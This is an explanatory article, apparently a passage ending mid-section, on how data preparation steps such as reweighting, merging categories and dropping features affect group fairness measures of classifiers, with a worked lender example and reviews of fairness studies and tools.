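# Reweighting, merging categories and removing features: how data preparation changes the fairness of machine-learning models

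## Data preparation and the measurement of group fairness

Data preparation, or pre-processing, is any change to a dataset before training a machine-learning model on it. An analyst might weight records, merge rare categories into "Other", drop columns, fill in missing values or correct errors. When the model will help decide who gets a loan or bail, each of these choices can change how it treats one group compared with another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study these differences, mostly between groups that differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts discrimination.

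The usual setting is supervised classification on tabular data. Each row of the table is a person and each column a feature, such as income or occupation. Another column holds the label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. A training algorithm uses rows with known labels to build a classifier, which then makes predictions about people whose labels are not yet known. Most classifiers compute a score and predict the favourable outcome for everyone above some threshold. Both older and newer kinds of model are in use. For example, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) and XGBoost (a large collection of small decision trees) as baselines, alongside TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained on many other tables.

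### A lender's records

Take a lender with records of 1,000 past applicants, who belong to four groups.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 700 | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| X | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Y | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Z | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 55% |

The base rate is the share of a group's records that carry the favourable label, which here is "approved". Groups Y and Z have the highest and the lowest base rates, but together they contain only 100 people, so a few records can greatly change any measurement of them. If a classifier wrongly refuses one more of Z's eight approved applicants, the share of Z's approved applicants that it classifies correctly falls by 12.5 percentage points. The same mistake in group W lowers that group's share by about a quarter of a point.

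The label records the lender's decision, not whether the applicant would have repaid. A classifier trained on these records learns to imitate the lender's past decisions, including any prejudice in them.

### Four measures of group fairness

Write G for a person's group, L for the label and D for the classifier's prediction, with 1 as the favourable value of L and D. For two groups a and b, the four common measures are:

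- Demographic parity difference, the gap in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction: |P(D=1 | G=a) − P(D=1 | G=b)|.
- Equal opportunity difference, the gap in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with the favourable label who also receive the favourable prediction: |P(D=1 | L=1, G=a) − P(D=1 | L=1, G=b)|.
- Equalized odds difference, the larger of two gaps: the one in the true positive rate and the one in the false positive rate, P(D=1 | L=0, G), which is the share of people with the unfavourable label who nevertheless receive the favourable prediction.
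- Predictive parity difference, the gap in precision, which is the share of favourable predictions that are correct: |P(L=1 | D=1, G=a) − P(L=1 | D=1, G=b)|.

A value of zero means the classifier satisfies the criterion. With more than two groups, a common choice is the largest gap between any two.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four measures that ignores the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity partly in response to it. They objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They also pointed out that it rules out even a perfect predictor. In the lender's table, a classifier that reproduced every label would score zero on the other three measures but still show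 a demographic parity difference of 20 points between W and X and 50 between Y and Z. Whether this counts against the measure or against the lender depends on how far one trusts the labels. Someone who thinks the lender wrongly refused many applicants from X has little reason to care that a classifier agrees with those refusals.

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that if the label is repayment rather than approval, the lender observes it only for people who got a loan. The lender can then compute precision but not the true positive rate, because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

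Names and abbreviations for fairness metrics vary between authors. "Statistical parity" usually means demographic parity, and "error rate balance" means equalized odds. *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on reaching equalized odds through pre-processing, uses "EOD" for equal opportunity difference, while other authors use it for equalized odds difference.

When base rates differ, the four measures cannot all be zero. A group's precision equals its true positive rate times its base rate, divided by the share of the group that receives the favourable prediction. So if two groups have the same true positive rate and the same share of favourable predictions but different base rates, their precision must differ.

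Suppose a classifier predicts approval for 420 people in W, 336 of them correctly, and for 80 people in X, 64 of them correctly. Both groups have a true positive rate and a precision of 80%, but the false positive rate is 30% in W (84 of 280) and 13.3% in X (16 of 120). Suppose the lender then achieves demographic parity by approving 40 more people from X, all of whom carry the label "refused".

| Gap between W and X, in percentage points | Original classifier | With 40 more approvals in X |
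|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 20.0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Predictive parity difference | 0 | 26.7 |

The equalized odds difference has stayed the same size only because the gap in false positive rates has reversed, and X now has the higher rate, at 46.7%. Accuracy in X, measured against the lender's labels, has dropped from 84% to 64%.

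The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that gives US criminal defendants a score for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second. Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then, in every group,

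FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, equal precision across the two groups means that their false positive rates, false negative rates or both must differ.

At a single threshold, a classifier can satisfy some pairs of fairness criteria. Garg and colleagues showed that equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together, but with unequal false positive rates, as in the original classifier in the table. Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together, but only if the groups' true positive rates are inversely proportional to their base rates. Scores are more constrained because they have to work at every threshold. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) gave a short proof that no useful score, short of a perfect one, can satisfy any two of three conditions: equal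 distributions of scores in both groups, equal error rates at every threshold, and the same meaning for a given score in both groups. They also proved that no finite checklist of fairness criteria certifies a model as fair, because as long as the two groups' features differ in distribution, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another one.

A claim that a data preparation step "improves fairness" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure of fairness. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports experiments on four standard datasets in which existing interventions shifted unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total, while better accuracy did reduce it.

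### Before, during and after training

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) defines three stages at which developers can try to reduce these gaps. Pre-processing transforms the training data. In-processing alters the learning algorithm so that it either minimises prediction error subject to a cap on unfairness or adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity it minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

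(Those authors, like most of the literature, reserve "pre-processing" for changes that aim at fairness. The wider meaning, any change before training, is more useful here, since the data pass through the same stage either way.)

Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that pre-processing does not assume a particular model will be trained on the data, and that both pre- and post-processing work with unmodified software libraries. However, neither gives direct control over what the model optimises. In-processing does, but it needs access to the training procedure, which the buyer of a finished model may not have. Post-processing needs only the predictions and each person's protected attribute.

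It is much less clear which stage works best. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared all three on four datasets. Reweighting, the main pre-processing method in their benchmark, reliably narrowed gaps between groups, especially in demographic parity, but often measurably reduced predictive performance. Two post-processing methods tended to offer better trade-offs. However, they were studying how these methods perform on differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records generated with enough added noise to limit the influence of any one real person. The ranking may not carry over to ordinary data.

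A larger comparison gives reason to doubt that a general ranking exists. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, training 5,440 models in all. In many cases the method changed the result by no more than 0.01 in either direction. Where the change was larger, gains in fairness often came with losses in accuracy, and no method was best throughout. How well the other features predict the protected attribute mattered for all seven methods. Two of the seven were pre-processing methods that rewrite the features, but the comparison did not include reweighting.

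### Steps for fairness and routine steps

In-processing and post-processing are optional, but a team can't really avoid preparing its data, so the preparation stage deserves attention even from people who don't plan to intervene for fairness.

Some data preparation is meant to improve fairness. The standard example is reweighting (often called "reweighing" in the literature), which leaves the contents of every record unchanged but gives records unequal weights, chosen so that group and label are statistically unrelated in the weighted data. In the lender's case, an approved applicant from X would count as more than one record, and an approved applicant from W as less than one.

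Most data preparation isn't meant to affect fairness. Analysts merge sparse categories (values that few records have) because models handle them badly, drop columns that look useless or mostly empty, and fill in missing values because many algorithms won't run without them. The default settings of FairGround, a software package that Simson and colleagues released with their study, are a good example of normal practice. The package keeps only an essential subset of columns. It replaces missing numbers with the median and missing categories with a placeholder, and it groups the rarer values in any column with more than 200 distinct values. For methods that require two groups, it also sorts the values of the protected attribute into a majority and a minority. The developers offer these defaults as transparent baselines, not as correct answers.

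These steps can affect fairness even when they aren't intended to. If the lender's analyst merges Y and Z into "Other", the table no longer shows its widest gap. Research data goes through similar preparation. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* used standard versions of datasets from the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which drops every row with a missing value. Routine choices like this may already have changed the gaps before any fairness methods are compared.

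### The datasets behind the evidence

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a handful of datasets:

- Adult: 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- German Credit: people who took out loans at a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975; the task is to predict whether they paid every instalment on time. (Coding errors make the borrowers' sex unrecoverable.)
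- COMPAS: defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014; the task is to predict a new arrest within two years.
- Folktables: five tasks from a newer US census survey, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time, with between about 620,000 and 3.2 million records each in the 2018 data.

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are the most widely used datasets in fairness research. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit, and advised scepticism about broad real-world claims based on any of them. The three datasets are still common. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found Adult in 48 studies, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30.

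The arbitrary $50,000 income cut-off in the Adult dataset affects measurements of both accuracy and fairness. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Folktables as a replacement, reports that in 1994 this income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of Black and female records therefore carry the unfavourable label, and a model can be accurate on these groups by predicting low income for nearly everyone in them. A standard logistic regression reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. With the cut-off at around $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more than it did near $50,000. The small accuracy losses reported for fairness interventions on Adult are therefore partly due to the choice of cut-off.

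COMPAS has a different weakness, which it shares with the lender's table. Its label records arrests, which depend on which places and people the police watch. Fabris and colleagues point out that a model with equal true positive rates across groups on such labels may still have unequal rates for actual offences.

### Which interventions researchers have studied

Deck, Zipperling and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 79 papers on changing the data to make models fairer, of which 38 were surveys and 41 were primary studies. They sorted the primary studies by type of intervention, and a study can fall under more than one type.

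| Intervention | Primary studies (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Removing records or reducing their influence | 23 |
| Adding records or increasing their influence | 20 |
| Generating synthetic data for thinly covered cases | 20 |
| Improving the quality of features | 16 |
| Improving the quality of labels | 13 |
| Removing features | 7 |
| Collecting new records | 5 |
| Collecting new features and labels | 1 |

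Thirty-five studies reworked data that had already been collected, six looked at collecting more, and none combined the two. The most common approach in the first group, used by 17 studies, was to give some records more influence and others less. Reweighting is a form of this approach, so it is among the better-studied steps.

The count of seven overstates the attention given to removing features, because it includes methods that rebalance the protected attribute or adjust the weights of records without dropping a column. Merging categories is not among the review's types of intervention, partly because Deck and colleagues excluded studies without a fairness-oriented objective, and people rarely merge categories for the sake of fairness. The review maps the methods without comparing how well they work, so its counts measure attention rather than success.

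## What it means to call a dataset fair

The four fairness measures apply to a classifier's predictions, and a dataset makes no predictions. People who call a dataset fair usually mean one of three things:

- The data are of good quality: accurate, reasonably complete and lawfully collected.
- The label is independent of the protected attribute, so every group has the same base rate.
- Models trained on the data will treat groups alike.

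Any of these three claims can be true while another is false, yet authors often switch between them. Tang and colleagues (2022), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue for distinguishing the last two, because an audit of the data concerns recorded outcomes and gives the same result whichever predictor someone trains later.

### Three small datasets

Suppose the lender has ten applicants from W and ten from X, and the only feature is whether a person has a steady job. The classifier predicts whichever outcome is more common among people with the same job status. Here are three datasets of this kind.

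| Dataset | Records correct? | Approved in the data | Approved by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven feature | Yes | 5 from W, 5 from X | 5 from W, 0 from X |
| Uneven labels | Yes | 6 from W, 4 from X | 5 from W, 5 from X |
| Scrambled labels | No | 5 from W, 5 from X | 5 from W, 5 from X |

In the "uneven feature" data, five people in W have a steady job, and the lender approved exactly those five. Nobody in X has one, and the lender approved five of them for reasons that the table doesn't record. Since only 5 of the 15 people without a steady job got approval, the classifier refuses all 15, including everyone in X. The records are correct and the base rates are equal, but the demographic parity difference is 50 points. (This is a scaled-up version of a four-person example from Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*.)

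In the "uneven labels" data, five of the ten people in each group have a steady job. The lender approved nine of the ten people with steady jobs, and one person from W without one. The classifier approves all ten people with steady jobs, five from each group, so the 20-point gap in the labels falls to zero in the predictions. It still doesn't satisfy every fairness measure, because it approves all four of the X applicants the lender approved but only five of the six from W.

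In the "scrambled labels" data, a sorting error has attached the labels to the wrong people. In each group, three of the five people with steady jobs and two of the five without are now labelled "approved". The classifier approves everyone with a steady job, and all four fairness measures are zero, although the labels are worthless.

### From gaps in labels to gaps in predictions

Classifiers can also magnify a small gap in the labels. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, imagine a hiring test that 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass. Mathematics graduates make up 80% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants, so the pass rates for men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. But a model that predicts "pass" or "fail" with as few errors as possible will pass every mathematician and fail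 every statistician, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points. If the model outputs probabilities instead, the gap stays at 1.2 points.

Equalized odds would prevent this kind of magnification. If the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are the same in both groups, the gap in predictions equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so it can't be larger than the gap in base rates. Without a condition like this on the classifier's errors, a fair dataset guarantees little. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) proves that discrimination in the predictions depends on both discrimination in the training data and the imbalance in the classifier's errors, so controlling only one of them is not enough.

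A dataset with accurate records can still lead to unequal errors, because its features may predict the outcome better for one group than for another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) uses "noise" for the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the available features. It proves that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal errors in both only if it uses more information or departs from that best predictor. Cleaning the data doesn't add variables, so the useful response may be to measure more of them.

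In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) compared label gaps with prediction gaps by training four kinds of model on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, 50 times each. The two gaps were mostly positively correlated when the models were trained on 60% samples, whose label gaps varied from draw to draw, but the correlation weakened with the full training set. The researchers suggest that models trained on more data avoid some of the bias. A simpler explanation may be that the label gap hardly varies between large samples, so a correlation is harder to detect.

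When they varied the number of features, there was no significant correlation. One would expect this, since dropping a column leaves the label gap exactly where it was. A label gap is therefore a cheap warning sign when new records arrive, but no help in choosing columns. (The paper also asserts that unbiased training data cannot lead to a biased model. The "uneven feature" data are a counterexample.)

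A dataset can also be prepared in more than one way, so any judgment about its fairness applies to a particular version. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared models on differently processed versions of a dataset called Bank. The models' rankings by predictive performance were stable across versions, but the second-best model for equalized odds on one version was the second-worst on another.

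### How FanFAIR scores a dataset

A dataset fairness score is a number meant to indicate how fair a dataset is, computed from the data alone before any model is trained. FanFAIR, a free Python tool aimed mainly at health data, gives this score as a percentage. *FanFAIR* (Gallese, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2025) describes the score's six components.

| Component | What goes into it | Does it compare groups? |
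|---|---|---|
| Balance | How evenly the records are spread over the values of the label | No |
| Numerosity | Rows per column, up to a maximum of 10 | No |
| Unevenness | Share of outliers, with 10% or more counted as the worst case | No |
| Incompleteness | Share of cells with missing values | No |
| Quality | A rating that experts enter by hand | Only if the experts do |
| Compliance | Yes or no for data protection, copyright, medical law, non-discrimination and ethics | Only under non-discrimination |

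The tool combines the components with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to "low" and partly to "high". Six rows per column, for example, counts as 0.6 high and 0.4 low. There are twelve rules, two for each component. The favourable rule has an output of 100 and the unfavourable one an output of 0, and the score is the weighted average

score = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where zᵢ is the output of rule i and wᵢ is the degree to which its condition holds. Because the two weights for each component add up to 1, this amounts to a plain average of the six components.

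Balance is the component whose name is most likely to mislead. For a label with K values that occur with shares p₁ to p_K, the current version computes

balance = 1 − √[(1 − Σ√(pₖ/K)) / (1 − √(1/K))].

Of the lender's 1,000 records, 55% are approvals and 45% are refusals, which gives a balance of 0.93 out of 1. The formula doesn't include the groups' base rates, which range from 20% to 70%.

Gallese and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their features "agnostic about the sensitive attribute" and planning to add checks of balance across groups. Their idea of fairness also comes partly from law and ethics, where unlawfully obtained data are unfair however a model uses them. This use of the word is reasonable, but it belongs to the first of the three claims. One of their two worked examples, a breast cancer dataset whose features describe cell nuclei, scored 70% without any comparison of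 patient groups.

In *Investigating Fairness with FanFAIR*, Rispoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025) added a check that does involve protected attributes. The user lists the sensitive variables, and the tool computes the absolute correlation of each with the label and passes the largest value to a further fuzzy rule. If the value is high, the advice is to remove the variable before training.

This check is closer to the second claim, but correlation is an awkward measure of gaps between groups because it shrinks when a group is small. In the lender's records, Z's approval rate is 36 points below everyone else's, and W's is 17 points above everyone else's. The correlation between group membership and approval, in absolute value, is 0.14 for Z and 0.15 for W, so the check would rank W's smaller gap as more serious.

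### The COVID-19 study

Rispoli and colleagues tried the extended tool on records of COVID-19 patients from pneumology departments in Italy. The task was to predict which patients treated with glucocorticoids, a class of steroid drugs, would die. The researchers scored four successive versions of the data.

| Version | Rows | Columns | FanFAIR score | Correlation of age with death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
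| Raw | 947 | 129 | 75.9% | 32% |
| Clean | 825 | 79 | 82.3% | 35% |
| Reseried | 825 | 57 | 83.8% | 35% |
| Selected | 825 | 10 | 84.3% | 35% |

The first step removed uninformative and mostly empty columns, patients who had not received glucocorticoids, and rows with clearly anomalous values. The second removed dates and reduced repeated measurements, such as a patient's levels of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), to a first value, a last value and a yes-or-no field for whether the measurement improved. The third kept only the outcome and the nine predictors that an earlier study had selected.

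They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on each version with default settings and five-fold cross-validation. Recall on deceased patients, the share of deaths that the model predicted, rose from 23.6% with the raw data to 40.9% with the selected data. Precision, the share of predicted deaths that were correct, rose from 72.8% to 78.4% in the clean version, then fell to 56.9% in the selected one. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 35.1% to 46.9%, with a peak of 51.7% in the reseried version.

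They conclude from these results that cleaning is "a way to improve (a measure of) fairness" as well as performance, and that the two need not conflict. The improvement in recall is real and matters in a hospital, but the conclusion about fairness is much weaker.

The score was almost certain to rise. The team entered the same quality rating (0.8) and full compliance for every version, so the changes had to come from the other components. Of the 8.4 points gained, 6.4 came from the first step, which dropped columns with at least half their values missing. Dropping such columns reduces incompleteness almost by definition, and the step also raised the number of rows per column from 7.3 to 10.4, past the point where numerosity reaches its maximum. None of this involves comparing older patients with younger ones, or men with women.

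Only one check involves protected attributes, and it measures their correlation with death. The correlation worsened for age, rising from 32% to 35%, and fell for sex from 2% to 0%. The selected version no longer contains sex but keeps age, although the tool's guidance is to remove sensitive variables that are highly correlated with the outcome.

Rispoli and colleagues' medical experts attribute the correlation between age and death to the well-known age pattern of mortality, and see no sign that older patients received worse treatment. The correlation rose to 35% because the patients removed from the data in the first step had lowered the average age of the deceased. The experts' explanation is plausible, since death is a fact about the patient rather than a decision like a lender's refusal, and nobody should expect it to be equally common at 40 and at 80. But if they are right, a high correlation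 between a sensitive variable and the label isn't by itself evidence of unfairness, and someone with medical knowledge has to decide what it means in each case.

The correlation also describes the labels and doesn't show how the model treats people. The study reports no error rates by age or sex, so the improvement in recall could have come with almost any change in fairness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 deaths are among older patients and 20 among younger ones. The first model predicts 19 of the 80 and 5 of the 20, so its recall is 24% overall and nearly the same in both groups. The second model predicts 40 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. Overall recall rises to 41%, but the gap in recall between the age groups grows from about 1 percentage point to 45.

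### Data bias profiles

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, use measures of data that compare groups. They want to make rules such as the EU's AI Act more concrete, since the Act requires checks for bias in data without defining how to do them. Two of the three parts of their data bias profile use the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive record above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

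- Underrepresentation is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Label bias is estimated by training a classifier on the labels and averaging two differences. One is the AUC within the advantaged group minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group. The other is the probability that a favourable record from the advantaged group outranks an unfavourable one from the disadvantaged group, minus the same probability with the groups swapped.
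- Proxy strength is the AUC of a classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute from the other features.

Since the last two require trained classifiers, the profile isn't strictly a dataset fairness score, although it needs no finished model.

To find out which of the three problems matters most, they deliberately damaged the training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In one set of experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In another they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, and ran each setting ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity difference in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

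| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | Data unchanged | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (US communities), race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
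| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Label bias had by far the largest effect. Removing the disadvantaged group altogether widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight cases, and for marital status the gap narrowed. This goes against the common belief that adding records from a disadvantaged group is the main route to fair models. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this result to justify neglecting inclusion. They suggest using scarce records from such groups for testing first, because it is otherwise almost impossible to assess how a model treats a group as small as the lender's Z.

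They also report that with 20% of the labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training can be better than including it. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so only the result for marital status looks reliable.

Proxies determine how much of the label bias falls on one group. When the other features reveal the protected attribute, a model can learn from the flipped labels that this group gets refused. With all labels flipped, the four cases with a proxy strength above 0.9 have the four largest gaps. Strong proxies alone don't produce a large gap. The chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, yet the gap in the unchanged data is only one point.

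When the proxies for group membership are weak, a model can't distinguish the group whose labels were flipped from other people, so its predictions get worse for everyone. This explains the odd figures for COMPAS, where the favourable label is "did not reoffend". Flipping all the favourable labels of Black defendants cut their true positive rate from 68% to 7%, but it also cut the rate for white defendants from 85% to 22%. With a support vector classifier, another standard type of model, the rate fell to zero in both groups, so there was no gap between them, but the classifier was no better than guessing.

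In these experiments, each measure rose as the researchers injected more of its type of bias, though the label bias measure barely rose on COMPAS. There is little evidence that the profile can predict discrimination in data without injected bias, because Ceccon and colleagues demonstrated the complete profile on only two datasets. Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, had high values for label bias and proxies, and a model trained on it had large gaps. Folktables had low values, and a model trained on it had small gaps. Removing the strongest proxy helped a lot on Adult and hardly at all on Folktables, as expected from their profiles.

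The label bias measure rises when one group's outcomes are harder to predict, but this can happen even when the labels are correct, because the features may be less informative about that group. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data in which the groups really differ. They recommend collecting several candidate labels and choosing among them with help from people who know the field. The profile handles only two groups at a time and has no thresholds for mild or excessive bias, so for now it is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

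## Reweighting: the formula and what it guarantees

Kamiran and Calders set out the standard formula for reweighting in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). Each record gets a weight that depends only on the person's group and label, and the training algorithm counts a mistake on a record with weight 2 as two mistakes. The lender needs to know every past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but doesn't have to ask future applicants for theirs.

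### The formula and its proof

Let P(g) be the share of records that belong to group g, P(y) the share that carry label y, and P(g, y) the share that do both. The weight of a record is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would combine g and y if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. A combination that is rarer than independence implies therefore gets a weight above 1. The proof that the weights work takes two lines:

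1. The weighted share of records with group g and label y is P(g, y) × w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y).
2. Summing this over the labels gives P(g), and summing it over the groups gives P(y), so each weighted joint share is the product of the two separate weighted shares, which is the definition of independence.

The proof requires every combination to occur at least once. If the lender had never approved anyone from Z, the formula would divide by zero, and no weights could raise the group's approval rate above zero.

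For an approved applicant from X, the weight is 0.2 × 0.55 / 0.08 = 1.375. Here are all eight.

| Group | Approved: records × weight | Refused: records × weight | Weighted approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 420 × 0.917 = 385 | 280 × 1.125 = 315 | 385 / 700 = 55% |
| X | 80 × 1.375 = 110 | 120 × 0.75 = 90 | 110 / 200 = 55% |
| Y | 42 × 0.786 = 33 | 18 × 1.5 = 27 | 33 / 60 = 55% |
| Z | 8 × 2.75 = 22 | 32 × 0.5625 = 18 | 22 / 40 = 55% |

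Each group keeps its original total weight, so Z still makes up 4% of the data. The approvals still add up to 550. Kamiran and Calders wanted to preserve this total because favourable outcomes are often limited, as when a bank can make only so many loans. The consequence is that raising X and Z means lowering W and Y. (They worked with two groups and suggested sorting a longer list into "deprived" and the rest. The formula doesn't need this, and merging groups first would change the weights.)

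The guarantee covers only the weighted labels. In the "uneven feature" data, only people in W had steady jobs, but half of each group had approval, so every weight is exactly 1. Reweighting therefore changes neither the dataset nor the classifier's 50-point gap.

Users of reweighting software may not learn from the manual what the method guarantees. The developers of AIF360 (the AI Fairness 360 toolkit) describe it as weighting each combination of group and label "to ensure fairness before classification". In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) report that they checked the toolkit's online documentation and could not find which notion of fairness reweighting is meant to achieve or whether it guarantees anything.

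### What the weights cost a small group

After reweighting, eight people account for 55% of Z's weight. Each of the eight went from 2.5% of the group's weight to 6.9%, so a mistyped income for any one of them has nearly three times the effect it would have had before.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, define it as the actual sample size divided by a "design effect". For unequal weights, the most common formula for the design effect is one that Leslie Kish proposed in 1965: 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). A little algebra turns this into

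effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The weights for Z add up to 40 and their squares add up to 8 × 2.75² + 32 × 0.5625² = 70.6, so the effective sample size is 40² / 70.6, or about 23.

| Group | Records | Effective sample size | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| X | 200 | 183 | 91% |
| Y | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Z | 40 | 23 | 57% |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 94% |

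An analyst who checks only the bottom row would see little to worry about.

The share that a group keeps depends on how far its base rate is from the overall rate, not on its size. If a group of 4,000 people had Z's base rate and the overall rate stayed at 55%, it would also keep 57%, but that would still be the equivalent of about 2,265 records. A small group that keeps the same share is left with far fewer. Small groups are also more likely to be far from the overall rate, because the large groups mostly determine it.

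Kish's formula is only a rough guide here. It suits weights that vary for reasons unrelated to what the analyst wants to estimate, and *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* advises caution where the weights and the variable of interest are deliberately related. Zipf and Valliant give an example where it is badly wrong. For a sample of 50 mental health organisations, Kish's formula gives a design effect of 6.3, which would make the sample equivalent to one of 8 organisations. A formula that accounts for the outcome gives 0.7, which would make it equivalent to one of 70.

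In the lender's case, the weights depend on the label by design and fix Z's weighted approval rate at 55%, so the figure of 23 applies only to the features. Z's weighted average income, for example, is 55% of the average among the eight approved applicants plus 45% of the average among the 32 refused ones. If incomes vary equally within the two sets, this weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 23 people.

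### Relabelling and resampling

Kamiran and Calders proposed other ways to reach the same totals. In relabelling, which they call "massaging", the analyst changes some of the labels. For a favoured and a deprived group, the number of labels to change in each is

M = (gap in base rates) × (size of one group) × (size of the other) / (size of both together).

With only W and X in the data, M is 0.2 × 700 × 200 / 900 = 31.1, or 32 when rounded up. To bring all four groups to a 55% approval rate, the lender would change 30 refusals in X and 14 in Z to approvals, and 35 approvals in W and 9 in Y to refusals.

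The analyst chooses these 88 people using a preliminary model, the "ranker", which scores everyone for how likely approval is. The analyst then changes the refused applicants with the highest scores to approved and the approved applicants with the lowest scores to refused, so the changes fall on borderline cases. The drawback is that the training data now contain 88 decisions the lender never made. Kamiran and Calders themselves call the approach "rather intrusive" and offer reweighting as the alternative.

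For learning algorithms that don't accept weights, resampling turns the weighted totals into actual numbers of records. In uniform sampling, the analyst draws records at random, with replacement, from each combination of group and label until the number drawn matches that combination's weighted total. For Z, this means 22 draws from the eight approved applicants and 18 from the 32 refused ones. On average, about 18 of the 32 refused applicants will not appear in the new dataset.

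Preferential sampling uses a ranker instead of a random draw to choose which applicants to duplicate or leave out. In Z, the new data contain two copies of each approved applicant, plus a third copy of the six with the lowest scores, and omit the 14 refused applicants with the highest scores. The reasoning is that discrimination is most likely to have changed the decision in borderline cases. That is plausible for a loan officer who gives favoured applicants the benefit of the doubt, but less so for one who rejects even strong applicants from Z without assessing them.

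Resampling has an advantage over weighting in stochastic gradient descent, a training method that adjusts the model after each small random batch of records. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) proves that if both techniques give records the same importance, the adjustments vary no more with resampling than with weighting.

### Weights that solve other problems

Two other kinds of weight also depend on the group, so they are easy to confuse with Kamiran and Calders' weights. Neither depends on the label, so neither changes any group's base rate.

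Weights that equalise group sizes are meant for a different problem. A model can do badly on a small group without much effect on its total error. With K groups and N records, every member of a group of size n gets the weight N / (K × n). In the lender's data that is 0.36 for W, 1.25 for X, 4.17 for Y and 6.25 for Z, so each group has a total weight of 250. These weights give Z's records more influence on the trained model, but Z's approval rate in the data is still 20%.

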